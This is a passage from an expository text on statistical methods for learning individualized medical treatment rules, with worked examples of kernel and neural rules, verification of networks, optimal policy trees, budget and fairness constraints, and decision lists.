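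However, a treatment rule learned from hospital records is much harder to validate than a diagnosis. Researchers can compare a predicted diagnosis with the one doctors later confirm, but they can only estimate the value of a treatment rule, and unmeasured confounding can bias that estimate even on held-out patients. Most learned treatment rules have not been tested in randomised trials, as aspirin eventually was. Until a rule has been tested this way, a clinician's review of it is among the few checks that do not depend on the same records.

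*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that learned from the records of pneumonia patients that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. Doctors noticed the problem because they could read the system's rules. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but the team decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern, and others like it, without anyone being able to see them.

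The same check can also lead clinicians to reject good advice, which is London's point about medical theories. Eight of the 24 clinicians in the sepsis study expected the model to reproduce existing guidelines, under which fluids come before vasopressors. When it recommended a vasopressor first, one of them objected, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." Another was "rapidly losing faith" in the system. Yet Sivaraman and colleagues cite some evidence that patients benefit from early vasopressors, and they point out that nobody can know whether the recommendation was the better choice.

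## Kernel and neural treatment rules, and why they are hard to audit

Researchers choose kernel rules and neural networks mainly to avoid approximation error, since both can represent a treatment rule of almost any shape. But nobody can read either one the way the doctors read the pneumonia system's rules.

Tschernutter and colleagues note that even in simple settings the best rule is often a complicated, nonlinear function of patients' characteristics. In one of their simulations, each patient has just two characteristics, and the treatment helps only patients whose values fall within a ring around the average. Patients closer to the average or farther from it do better without treatment. An eligibility score treats everyone on one side of a straight line. No straight line separates the ring from its surroundings, so the score stays wrong about many patients however much data the researchers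 collect. Statisticians call the class of such scores misspecified. A flexible class contains rules very close to the ring, and a method can find one if it has enough data. With too little data, it may fit noise instead, which increases the estimation error.

### Outcome-weighted learning with a kernel

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules Using Outcome Weighted Learning*, introduced outcome-weighted learning, the version of the classification problem that uses the treatment each patient received as the label. Let A be +1 for treated patients and −1 for untreated ones, and let $w_i = Y_i / \hat p_{T_i}(X_i)$ be each patient's weight. The rule treats a patient when a decision function f is positive. The ideal f has the smallest weighted error:

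$$\min_f\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\, 1\{A_i \neq \text{sign} f(X_i)\}$$

To make the minimum easier to find, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues replaced the count of errors with the hinge loss, which they took from a standard classification method called the support vector machine:

$$\min_f\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - A_i f(X_i)\big) + \lambda \lVert f \rVert^2$$

For a treated patient, the hinge loss is 0 if f is 1 or more, 0.5 if f is 0.5, and 2 if f is −1. The loss grows steadily as f falls below 1, so an optimiser can follow the slope to reduce it. If no weight is negative, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so the search can't get stuck at a worse solution. The last term penalises complicated functions, and λ sets how strongly.

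None of this makes the rule unreadable yet. If f is a weighted sum of characteristics, the result is an ordinary eligibility score. *An application of weighted support vector machines to individualized second-line therapy selection* uses this linear form to choose between two classes of drug for patients with Parkinson's disease who already take levodopa. To get a flexible rule, researchers add a kernel, a function that measures how similar two patients are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

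$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 for two identical patients and falls towards 0 as they become less alike, at a speed that σ controls. With this kernel, the solution always has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, k(x_i, x) + b$$

where the sum runs over the past patients. Treated patients have a positive or zero $a_i$ and untreated patients a negative or zero one, and a patient with a larger weight $w_i$ can have a larger $a_i$. Suppose that only three past patients count, with $a_i$ of 2, −1.5 and 1, and that b is −0.3. A new patient whose similarity to them is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 gets f = 1.6 − 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the rule recommends treatment. In effect, it treats people who resemble treated patients who did well.

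Some past patients drop out of the sum because f matches the treatment they received by a comfortable margin. But in a trial that assigned treatment by coin toss, any sensible rule will differ from the treatment received for about half of the patients, and all of them stay in the sum. A kernel rule learned from a thousand patients will therefore usually include terms for hundreds of them.

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues proved that the method is consistent, so the learned rule approaches the best one given enough data. They also derived a finite-sample bound on its regret relative to the best possible rule. They tried the method on data from patients with chronic depression. *Optimizing Allocation to Telehealth and In-Person Prolonged Exposure for Women Veterans* uses it to choose between remote and in-person therapy for trauma.

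The weights cause trouble in samples of ordinary size. Two patients with outcomes of 1 and 3, each with an even chance of treatment, have weights of 2 and 6. Adding 100 to every patient's outcome changes these weights to 202 and 206, which are nearly equal, so the method mostly learns to reproduce the treatments that patients happened to receive. The added constant would cancel out with unlimited data, but with a thousand patients it adds a lot of noise. Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues (2015) criticise the method's performance in *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules* and instead weight patients by the residual, the part of the outcome that the patient's characteristics do not predict.

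### A neural network trained on the same loss

Residuals can be negative, and so can doubly robust scores. A negative weight would spoil the hinge loss, because the method could then lower the total without limit by getting that patient more and more wrong. Tschernutter and colleagues solve this by flipping the label of any patient with a negative weight and keeping only the size of the weight. In terms of the doubly robust score, the problem becomes

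$$\min_f\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\hat\Gamma_i|\, \max\big(0,\; 1 - \text{sign}(\hat\Gamma_i)\, f(X_i)\big) + \text{penalty}$$

The function f can be a neural network, which consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The most common is the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Tschernutter and colleagues used layers of 128, 128 and 64 units and a single output, whose sign determines whether a patient is treated. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It stops once the loss has not improved for ten rounds.

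A kernel rule has one best solution for given settings, but two neural networks trained from different random weights can end with almost the same loss and still recommend different treatments for some patients. An auditor therefore has to examine a network again each time the hospital retrains it.

### Treating whenever the estimated effect is positive

An indirect method produces a plug-in rule, which treats every patient whose estimated CATE is above zero. Many current methods estimate the CATE in two stages. The first stage fits the outcome and propensity models and calculates each patient's doubly robust score. The second fits a model, often a neural network, that predicts this score from the patient's characteristics and so estimates the average score of similar patients.

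In *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making*, Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025) see a practical advantage in this approach. It estimates the benefit of treatment, such as four percentage points of survival, which a doctor can compare with a drug's side effects. Training with the hinge loss doesn't provide such an estimate, because only the sign of f has a clear meaning.

However, they also proved that the most accurate CATE model in a class can lead to worse decisions than a less accurate one. In an invented example of this, four equally large groups of patients have increasingly severe disease, and researchers will accept only a straight line as their model of the treatment's effect on survival, in percentage points.

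| Severity | True effect | Most accurate line | Less accurate line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −7 | −1 |
| 2 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| 3 | +4 | +3 | +3 |
| 4 | +6 | +8 | +5 |

The most accurate line has an average squared error of 7.5, against 21 for the other. It comes close to the large harm in the first group, but as a result has the wrong sign in the second. A plug-in rule based on it would leave the second group untreated and save 2.5 lives per hundred patients compared with treating nobody. A rule based on the less accurate line, which has the right sign everywhere, would save 3. The decision depends only on the sign, but squared error depends on accuracy everywhere, including in groups where the decision is obvious.

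Frauen and colleagues' theorem also covers neural networks. For any fixed architecture, there is some true effect for which the most accurate network makes worse decisions than another network with the same architecture. With unlimited data, the problem disappears if the model class contains the true CATE, so it should matter less for very flexible models. But researchers often smooth such models to avoid fitting noise, or restrict them so that people can read them, and either step can bring the problem back. Frauen and colleagues propose training for accuracy and value together, with a setting γ that runs from pure accuracy at 0 to pure value at 1.

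### Whether anyone over 60 gets the drug

Suppose a drug has severe side effects in older people, and an auditor wants to know whether a rule ever gives it to anyone over 60. With the box rule from the HIV trial, the auditor only has to read the age column. Clause 1 goes up to 62 and clause 5 up to 66, so the rule gives the combination to some patients over 60 but to nobody over 66. With a tree, the auditor follows the branches that a patient over 60 could take. With an eligibility score, the auditor calculates one sum, setting every characteristic other than age to the value that most favours treatment.

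A kernel rule learned from the same trial could contain up to 1,056 reference patients with 12 characteristics each, or 12,672 measurements, plus a weight for every patient. A hospital that shares the rule also shares these patients' data. The rule has no coefficient for age. Age affects the recommendation only through the similarity to each reference patient, which combines it with the other 11 characteristics. A 70-year-old might get the drug because their other characteristics resemble those of some 55-year-olds who did well on it. To check that the rule never recommends the drug to anyone over 60, an auditor would have to find the highest value of f among all possible patients over 60. The function can have many peaks, and a search that climbs one of them may miss a higher one.

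Tschernutter and colleagues' network, applied to the 12 characteristics in the HIV data, would have

$$(12+1)\cdot 128 + (128+1)\cdot 128 + (128+1)\cdot 64 + (64+1) = 26{,}497$$

parameters, about 25 for every patient in the trial. No single parameter means anything to a doctor. If the network's 320 hidden units are ReLUs, each of them is either on (it passes its sum along) or off (it returns zero). Once the auditor fixes which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and standard software can quickly check whether any patient over 60 with that pattern gets the drug. But 320 units have 2³²⁰ possible patterns, a number with 97 digits. Most of these patterns never occur, though the auditor doesn't know in advance which ones do.

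In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. For example, one treated 61-year-old is enough to show that a network treats someone over 60, but no known method can quickly rule this out for every network that treats nobody over 60. This is a worst-case result, so a particular network may still be easy to check.

### Trying the rule on test patients

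The simplest defence of flexible rules is that auditors can test a rule by running it, without having to read it. For example, they can run it on the records of 10,000 patients over 60 and count how many would get the drug. A single treated patient shows that the rule treats some people over 60. If there are none, and the records are a random sample of the hospital's patients over 60, the auditors can be 95% confident that the rule treats fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of them, which is good enough for many purposes.

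This assurance applies only to the population that the sample came from. Another hospital may have more patients with an unusual combination of characteristics for which the rule behaves differently. Auditors can test the rule on invented patients, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Ten values for each of 12 characteristics make a trillion combinations. A computer testing a million per second would take about 12 days to try them, and could still miss changes in the recommendation between neighbouring values. An exhaustive search is infeasible with the 200 measurements in the heart-failure study.

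Software can also search for a treated older patient by repeatedly changing an invented older patient's characteristics in whichever direction raises f. This finds many violations that random testing would miss, but not all. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test networks whose designers deliberately hid violations that standard searches have trouble finding. An auditor could instead train a surrogate tree to imitate the network and read the tree, but the answer would hold only where the tree and the network agree.

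### Building monotonicity into the network

Developers can make some questions easy to answer by restricting the network before they train it. For example, they can guarantee that f never rises with age by constraining the signs of the weights that connect age to the output. If such a network does not treat a patient at 60, it will not treat an otherwise identical patient at 75. The auditor then only has to check patients just over 60, although their other 11 characteristics can still vary.

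If the network is monotone in all 12 characteristics, one test is enough. The auditor invents a patient barely over 60 and sets every other characteristic to the end of its range that most favours treatment. If the network does not assign treatment to this patient, it assigns treatment to nobody over 60 within those ranges.

A network with this guarantee cannot represent every rule, because it must be monotone. It cannot represent the best rule in the earlier four-group example, where older age makes treatment a worse choice for patients without kidney disease and a better one for patients with it. Monotonicity can therefore bring back the approximation error that researchers chose a network to avoid. The constraint makes sense when doctors have good reason to believe that the effect runs in one direction.

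### Proofs about small networks

Formal verification aims to prove a property for every possible input. Katz and colleagues developed a verification method, Reluplex, for 45 networks that warn drones of collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out faults between the tested points. Reluplex delays deciding whether a ReLU is on or off as long as possible. After it had considered both cases for about 10% of the ReLUs, the resulting limits often determined the state of the rest.

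One property concerned how the networks score the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, taking about 2.7 hours each on average, and timed out on the other four. It also found that 35 networks violated a related property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice in such situations. Katz and colleagues report that these violations later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

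Verification is much faster today. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check on the same aircraft networks, though some of those checks had originally taken days. It also included properties of the form "if the inputs are in these ranges, the output must be in that range", which is the form of the question about patients over 60. The HIV network would have only slightly more units than the aircraft networks, so an auditor might well get an answer. However, the HIV network would have more than twice as many inputs, and Katz and colleagues partly blamed a wide range of inputs for one of their failures. Larger networks are still difficult to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that a leading tool failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks on image classifiers within 1,000 seconds each, even though the developers had trained those classifiers with verification in mind.

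Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, verified a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. It has layers of 128 and 64 units and takes five inputs: drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They proved that no dose takes the concentration above the safe limit for any patient aged 18 to 89 who weighs 50 to 100 kg and whose other measurements are within stated ranges. A second, computer-checked proof extends this from one dose to any number of doses. (*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies formal verification to rules for treating sepsis.)

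The proof by Sirman and colleagues models the body as a single container and assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip. They trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections. A network that gave everyone a negligible dose would pass the same safety check, but its patients might die of their infections. Proving that a rule obeys a limit is much easier than proving that it has a high value, because the value depends on how real patients respond.

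A verifier usually searches every combination of values within the stated ranges, so it may report a violation for a combination that no living person has. Verifiers can also contain bugs, which is why the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards only 10 for a right one.

A more basic limitation is that a verifier checks only the properties that someone specifies. The doctors who read the pneumonia system's rules could see the odd rule about asthma without having suspected it beforehand. With a network, someone would have had to think of checking asthma, and then of checking every other pattern that might be equally dangerous.

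### Leaving uncertain cases to the clinician

Gutman and colleagues propose that a system make no recommendation when it is unclear whether treatment would help. For each patient, the system calculates a range of plausible values for the CATE. It recommends treatment if the whole range is above zero and recommends against treatment if the whole range is below zero. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the clinician decides. This makes a rule less likely to act on weak evidence, and it works with any method that can produce such a range.

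The range can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from limited and noisy data, and it shrinks as researchers add patients. Causal uncertainty comes mainly from possible unmeasured confounding, and it may shrink if researchers record a missing confounder. To allow for unmeasured confounding, analysts assume a maximum strength for any hidden confounder and widen the range accordingly. For example, if the statistical range for a patient is +2 to +9 percentage points of survival, the system would recommend treatment. If allowing for a moderately strong confounder widens the range to −1 to +12, the system defers instead.

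The analysts must use judgement to choose that maximum strength. If they allow only for statistical uncertainty, deferral may not protect against the kind of mistake the pneumonia system made. With enough patients, the uncertainty range around a misleading pattern like the one for asthma could be narrow, and the system would give the wrong advice instead of deferring.

The auditor also has to check when the system defers. Deferral depends on the same unreadable models as the recommendations, so nobody can see from the rule which patients it leaves to their doctors. The system's value then depends partly on what those doctors decide. If it defers for nearly everyone over 60, for instance, older patients will mostly get the care they would have had without it, and any improvement will go to younger patients.

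## Treatment trees and the search for the best one

An auditor can check a treatment tree by following its branches, without verification software, but finding the best tree is harder. A tree of depth two uses at most two questions to assign each patient to one of up to four leaves. With 2,000 patients and ten continuous characteristics, such as age or blood pressure, there are more than a trillion such trees. Researchers have developed several ways to find the best one without trying them all.

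### Adding up the scores

This example has eight patients, two in each combination of age and severity. Each number is one patient's doubly robust score, which estimates that patient's gain from treatment.

| | Mild symptoms | Severe symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | +2, +1 | −3, −1 |
| Older | −2, −2 | +4, +2 |

A tree's total is the sum of the scores of the patients it treats. The formula given earlier also subtracts the scores of untreated patients, but both versions select the same tree because the sum of all eight scores is fixed. Once the questions are chosen, the leaves are easy to fill in. The tree should treat everyone in a leaf if their scores add up to more than zero.

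Treating nobody yields 0 and treating everyone yields 1. If the tree splits only on age, the younger patients' scores add up to −1 and the older patients' to 2, so it assigns treatment to the older patients and yields 2. Splitting only on severity also yields 2. A tree that splits on both can assign treatment to younger patients with mild symptoms and older patients with severe ones, for a total of 3 + 6 = 9. No rule could do better on these scores, because 9 is the sum of all the positive ones.

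An ordinary decision tree predicts outcomes rather than choosing treatments. Suppose severe symptoms halve a patient's chance of survival, and a drug raises that chance by five percentage points for everyone. A tree that predicts survival would split on symptoms first. A treatment tree would need no splits, because everyone should get the drug. A tree that predicts the effect of treatment can also make unnecessary splits, such as separating patients who gain two points from those who gain twelve, when both groups should be treated.

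Some earlier methods estimated outcomes and chose treatments in the same tree, by comparing treated and untreated patients within each leaf. *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, half of the patients are healthy, with an outcome of 1 if untreated and 0.8 if treated. The other half are sick, with an outcome of 0 if untreated and 0.2 if treated. Doctors treat 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones.

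The best tree treats only the sick and has a value of 0.6. But untreated patients have an average outcome of 0.9, since most of them are healthy, while treated patients average 0.26. A 2017 method by Kallus therefore gives a higher score to a tree that splits on an irrelevant characteristic and treats nobody, estimating its value at 0.9 when the true value is 0.5.

Doubly robust scores avoid this mistake if the models behind them are good. As *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) notes, those models can also use a large set of characteristics while the tree uses a smaller set available at the time of the decision.

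### What a greedy search misses

The traditional way to build a tree is greedy. The program picks the question that helps most by itself, splits the patients, picks the best next question in each group, and never revisits earlier choices. In the eight-patient example, the best first question raises the total only from 1 to 2. A greedy program that stops when a split gains little might stop there, or treat everyone, and miss a second question that would bring the total to 9.

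If the program always continued to depth two, it would find the best tree in this example, because both possible first questions lead to it. With a third characteristic, it can miss the best tree even then. Suppose one patient in each of the four cells has diabetes, and these patients' scores are +2, −1, −2 and +4. Treating only the diabetic patients yields 3, more than any rule based on age or severity alone, so the greedy program chooses diabetes as its first question. Neither age nor severity then improves the total in either half. The greedy tree scores 3, while the best tree, which does not use diabetes, scores 9.

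An exact search avoids this by evaluating each first question by the best tree that can follow it. However, the resulting tree is guaranteed to be the best only for the scores in the data. In the example, each cell's total depends on only two noisy scores, and an exact search will fit a chance pattern as readily as a real one.

### Exhaustive search

The standard exact program is policytree, which implements a method by Zhou, Athey and Wager. Sverdrup, Kanodia and colleagues (2020), in *policytree*, describe how it works. Let $R_d(S)$ be the highest total that a tree of depth d can reach on a group S of patients. Then

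$$R_d(S) = \max_{\text{splits}} \big[R_{d-1}(S_{\text{left}}) + R_{d-1}(S_{\text{right}})\big], \qquad R_0(S) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i \in S}\hat\Gamma_i\Big)$$

The program tries every possible first question. For each one, it finds the best smaller tree on each side and adds the two trees' totals. It then keeps the full tree with the highest sum.

Much of the reduction in computation comes from solving the two sides separately. With 2,000 patients and ten continuous characteristics, there are about 20,000 possible first questions. Each leaves about 20,000 possible second questions, counting both sides. The program therefore considers about 400 million cases instead of more than a trillion combinations.

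For N patients, P characteristics, D treatments and depth k, the main part of the run time grows in proportion to

$$P^k N^k (\log N + D)$$

Doubling the number of patients therefore makes a depth-two search about four times as long and a depth-three search about eight times as long. Cussens, Hatamyar and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Learning of Optimal Policy Trees*, timed policytree against their own exact program, fastpolicytree, on simulated patients. These are their average times with two treatments to choose from:

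| Patients | Characteristics | Depth | policytree | fastpolicytree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 continuous | 2 | 0.7 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 2,000 | 10 continuous | 2 | 2.8 seconds | 1.0 second |
| 1,000 | 10 continuous | 3 | 1.2 hours | 7.6 minutes |
| 2,000 | 10 continuous | 3 | 9.3 hours | 47 minutes |
| 10,000 | 60 binary | 2 | 2.4 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| 10,000 | 60 binary | 3 | 41 minutes | 5.5 seconds |

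For 2,000 patients with continuous characteristics, adding a third level to the tree makes policytree's search take nearly 12,000 times as long. If a fourth level multiplied the time by the same factor, the search would take about 12 years. Binary characteristics are much easier to search because each allows only one split, whereas age allows a split between any two neighbouring ages in the data.

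A common shortcut is to test fewer cut-offs. When Cussens and colleagues had policytree test only every tenth cut-off, the estimated value of the trees differed slightly from that of the exact trees at 1,000 patients, with no measurable difference at 10,000. Bodory, Mascolo and Lechner (2024) describe a program in *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest* that by default tests 100 evenly spaced values of each continuous characteristic. They still find trees deeper than four levels difficult with a moderate amount of data.

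### Skipping splits that cannot win

Both programs in the table find trees with the same total. Cussens and colleagues made theirs faster partly by having it skip splits that can't beat the best tree found so far. Suppose that splitting at age 60 gives a total of 50, and the best tree so far has 58. Changing the cut-off to 61 moves three patients, with scores of +2, −1 and +3, to the other side. At best, this corrects the treatment of all three and adds 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. The new total can't exceed 56, so the program skips that cut-off without searching for the trees below it.

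The program also stores its intermediate results. Patients who are under 60 and have severe symptoms form the same group whichever question comes first, so the program only has to find the best tree for them once. It stops early if it finds a tree that gives every patient the treatment with the higher score, as the best tree in the eight-patient example does.

The speedup in the table ranges from about twofold to more than 600-fold and is largest for binary characteristics. When there were three treatments instead of two, the speedup cut the depth-three search on 2,000 patients with continuous characteristics from 12 hours to 14 minutes.

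### Dynamic programming on yes-or-no questions

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, 2023) presents STreeD, a program that takes this approach further. Analysts must first turn every characteristic into yes-or-no questions, such as "over 50?" and "over 65?". Like fastpolicytree, STreeD solves the two sides of each split separately, stores the results and skips splits that cannot lead to a better tree. It also has a fast method for the last two levels of a tree, which require most of the computation.

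The eight patients show how this method works. The program adds up the scores of everyone (1), of the older patients (2), of those with severe symptoms (2) and of those who are both older and severely ill (6). The other cells follow by subtraction:

- older and mild: 2 − 6 = −4
- younger and severe: 2 − 6 = −4
- younger and mild: 1 − 2 − 2 + 6 = 3

The program computes the sums for every pair of questions in one pass through the records. It can then use those sums to compare all trees of depth two without rereading the records.

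Van der Linden and colleagues tested STreeD on the records of 3,367 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, using 29 yes-or-no questions and trees of up to five levels. It was orders of magnitude faster than exhaustive search and the mixed-integer method of Jo and colleagues. However, the resulting tree is the best only for the cut-offs the analysts chose. If the right threshold is 58 and they offered only 50 and 65, the search cannot find it. Jo and colleagues saw little harm from grouping values this way in their tests, and suggest that it can even prevent some overfitting.

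### General solvers and local search

Jo and colleagues use mixed-integer optimisation. They describe the tree with many variables that are each 0 or 1. One might record whether the first question is "over 65?", and another whether a certain leaf assigns the drug. Linear constraints ensure that these choices form a proper tree. For instance, a patient can go left only if their answer sends them there. A commercial solver then looks for the values that give the highest total.

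Because the solver is built for general problems, it doesn't exploit the structure of trees as well as the specialised programs do. On 3,000 warfarin patients, it took on the order of 100 seconds to find the best tree of depth two, whereas policytree took less than ten. At depths three and four, it did not finish within four hours, but it returned usable trees and a guarantee that the best tree would be less than 20% better.

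The Optimal Policy Trees method gains speed by giving up the guarantee of finding the best tree. It uses coordinate descent, which starts with a complete tree and improves one split at a time until no single change helps. *Towards Optimal Valve Prescription for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement (TAVR) Surgery* (2025) applies the method to choosing an artificial heart valve, with the aim of reducing the number of patients who need a pacemaker afterwards.

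Despite the name, such a search can miss the optimum, as van der Linden and colleagues point out. Suppose it reaches a tree that splits the eight patients only by diabetes, with a total of 3. Splitting by age or severity instead lowers the total to 2, and adding one more split gains nothing. The search would have to make two changes at once to reach 9. Running it again from different starting trees makes such a failure less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

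Another compromise is to find the best shallow tree and then grow another inside each of its leaves. Bodory and colleagues tried this on data from a South African lender that had randomised its interest rates. Stacking trees of depth two in this way gave an estimated return of 685 rand per person, compared with 652 for a single tree of depth two and 701 for the best tree of depth four.

### Limits on leaf size and on the number treated

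Analysts often require each leaf to contain a minimum number of patients, so that no recommendation depends on a handful of noisy scores. The limit also speeds up the search and tends to shorten the tree, but it can lower the total. If each leaf had to contain at least three of the eight patients, the tree could contain only one question and the total would be at most 3.

A budget is harder to handle because the two sides of a split share one supply of doses. The best tree for the older patients may use doses that would do more good among the younger ones. STreeD therefore keeps several candidates for each side. It would keep "treat nobody" (no doses, total 0) and "treat severe symptoms" (two doses, total 6) for the older patients, and "treat nobody" and "treat mild symptoms" (two doses, total 3) for the younger ones. The best combination gives a total of 9 with four doses and 6 with two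 or three. With a single dose, a depth-two tree treats nobody, because every leaf reached after two questions holds two patients.

The mixed-integer method can include a budget as another constraint. In simulations by Jo and colleagues, about half the patients needed the treatment. When the tree could treat only 5% of all patients, the share receiving the right treatment fell from as much as 78% to 57%.

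Bodory and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the score of every treated person, and raise the penalty until few enough people qualify for treatment. A penalty of 2 per person would lower the total for the two younger patients with mild symptoms from 3 to −1, and the total for the two older patients with severe symptoms from 6 to 2. The tree would then assign treatment only to the older group.

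They applied this to Oregon's 2008 lottery for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The outcome was whether a person saw a primary care doctor within a year. Without a budget limit, the best trees gave everyone access, and an estimated 55.0% of people would have seen a doctor. With access limited to about half of the people, the estimate was 52.9% for a tree of depth two and 53.5% for depths three and four, compared with 51.5% for giving access to a random half.

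The budget also changed what a reader can learn from the tree. The unrestricted rule gave access to everyone. The restricted tree of depth two gave access to people aged 37 to 51, and to older people if they lived in a metropolitan area. The unrestricted trees also covered people in their twenties, who lost access under the budget because others ranked higher. A reader who sees only the restricted tree might conclude that Medicaid does nothing for them, so anyone who publishes such a tree should print the budget next to it.

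### Fairness across groups

Jo and colleagues' method allows fairness constraints that limit the difference between groups in either treatment rates or outcomes. In their warfarin test, a limit on the estimated difference in outcomes mostly closed the gap between White patients and others. Such limits apply to estimates, so the true gap can still be larger or go in the opposite direction.

Leaving sex or nationality out of the tree does not make treatment shares equal across groups, because other characteristics carry some of the same information. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues show this in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), using Swiss records on unemployed people. Their trees assign people to programmes such as computer courses based on age, past earnings and whether they have a degree. The outcome is the number of months in work over the next 31 months. They measured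 the association between programme and group (Swiss or foreign, men or women) on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Months in work | Association with group |
|---|---|---|
| Tree that may use sex and nationality | 17.909 | 0.459 |
| Tree without them | 17.882 | 0.266 |
| Tree adjusted for fairness | 17.884 | 0.087 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.873 | 0 |

Bearth and colleagues adjusted the tree by replacing each characteristic with the person's rank within their own group. A foreign woman who earns more than 70% of foreign women counts the same as a Swiss man who earns more than 70% of Swiss men. This removed most of the association, with a loss of less than one day of work per person compared with the tree that could use sex and nationality.

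Equal shares reduced value only slightly here, largely because sending everyone to a computer course is perfectly equal and almost as good as any of the trees, as the last row of the table shows. Where groups need different treatments, equal shares could reduce value much more or even make no sense. Bearth and colleagues give the example of courses in the local language, which would only delay native speakers in finding work.

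The adjustment also makes the tree harder to read. Nobody can apply a cut-off like "the 33rd percentile of your group" without a table, so Bearth and colleagues convert the ranks back into years and francs. Each of the four groups then has its own tree, with the same questions but different thresholds. When a cut-off falls among people with the same recorded value, the split becomes partly random, and the tree might send 80% of them one way and 20% the other. A doctor using such a tree would have to explain to two patients of the same age, with the same test results, that they are getting different treatments because one is a man and the other a woman, or because of a random draw.

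## Decision lists, box rules and scores

In 1985, Gail and Simon used data from a breast cancer trial to propose a treatment rule with a single clause. Patients aged 50 or under with a progesterone receptor level of 10 or less get chemotherapy alone, and everyone else also gets tamoxifen. They chose the two characteristics by clinical judgement. *List-based Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang, 2016) applied an algorithm to data from 1,164 patients in the same trial, with five characteristics to choose from. The algorithm selected the same two, with cut-offs of 51 years and a receptor level of 3. The two rules recommend the same treatment for 92% of the patients.

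Both are decision lists. Longer lists can handle more than two treatments, as in Zhang's list for chronic depression, learned from a trial with 647 complete records:

1. If the patient has marked physical anxiety and mental slowing, give the antidepressant nefazodone.
2. Otherwise, if the patient has high overall anxiety and severe sleep disturbance, give psychotherapy.
3. Otherwise, give both.

Zhang allows at most two characteristics in each clause, which makes every clause easy to check but prevents the list from expressing some rules. Suppose a treatment helps patients who have exactly one or all three of diabetes, kidney disease and high blood pressure, and harms everyone else. Any clause about two of these conditions covers patients with and without the third, so it assigns some of them the wrong treatment. No list of such clauses can express the best rule, however long it is, but a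 tree of depth three can.

### Building a list clause by clause

Zhang's first algorithm starts with the best single treatment for everyone. It then tries every one-clause list and keeps the one with the highest doubly robust estimate of value, unless the gain is smaller than about 1.6 standard errors. With that clause fixed, it looks for the best second clause, and so on up to ten clauses.

At each step the algorithm also keeps a reversed version of the clause. "If over 60, treat; otherwise, do not treat" is the same rule as "if 60 or under, do not treat; otherwise, treat". But later clauses can refine only the "otherwise" group, so the two versions can lead to different lists.

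This greedy search can stop too early. In an example from Zhang, patients differ in one characteristic, x, whose values are evenly spread between −2 and 2. The treatment helps patients with x below 0 or above 1 and harms those in between. The best rule is a short list: if x is at most 0, treat; otherwise, if x is at most 1, do not treat; otherwise, treat. Its average outcome is 1.42, compared with 1.33 for treating everyone and 1.00 for a list with only the first clause, which leaves everyone above 0 untreated. Since no single clause beats treating everyone, the algorithm never reaches the second clause.

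Zhang's later algorithm avoids this by first fitting a flexible outcome model. When it evaluates a clause, it assumes that all the patients whom the list has not yet matched will get the treatment that the flexible model recommends. For a first clause that gives treatment t to the patients in a region R, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big[1\{X_i\in R\}\,\hat\mu_t(X_i)+1\{X_i\notin R\}\,\max_s\hat\mu_s(X_i)\Big]+\zeta\cdot\text{share}(R)+\eta\,\big(2-\text{size}(R)\big)$$

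where share(R) is the proportion of patients in the region and size(R) is the number of characteristics in the clause. In the example, "if x is at most 0, treat" now loses nothing, because the model handles everyone else correctly. A clause that covers a single patient would lose nothing either, so ζ rewards clauses that cover many patients. The last term rewards clauses with fewer characteristics.

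The new search is optimistic because later clauses may not be able to match the flexible model. Zhang proved that the learned list approaches the one the same procedure would choose with unlimited data. But that list depends on ζ and η, and it need not be the best list of its length. The guaranteed rate of convergence gets slower with each clause unless all the characteristics are discrete.

### Paying for tests

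A patient who matches an early clause can skip the tests that only later clauses need. In the depression list, patients who match the first clause don't need the sleep score. The order of the clauses therefore affects the cost even when it doesn't affect anyone's treatment. Take these two lists, which always agree:

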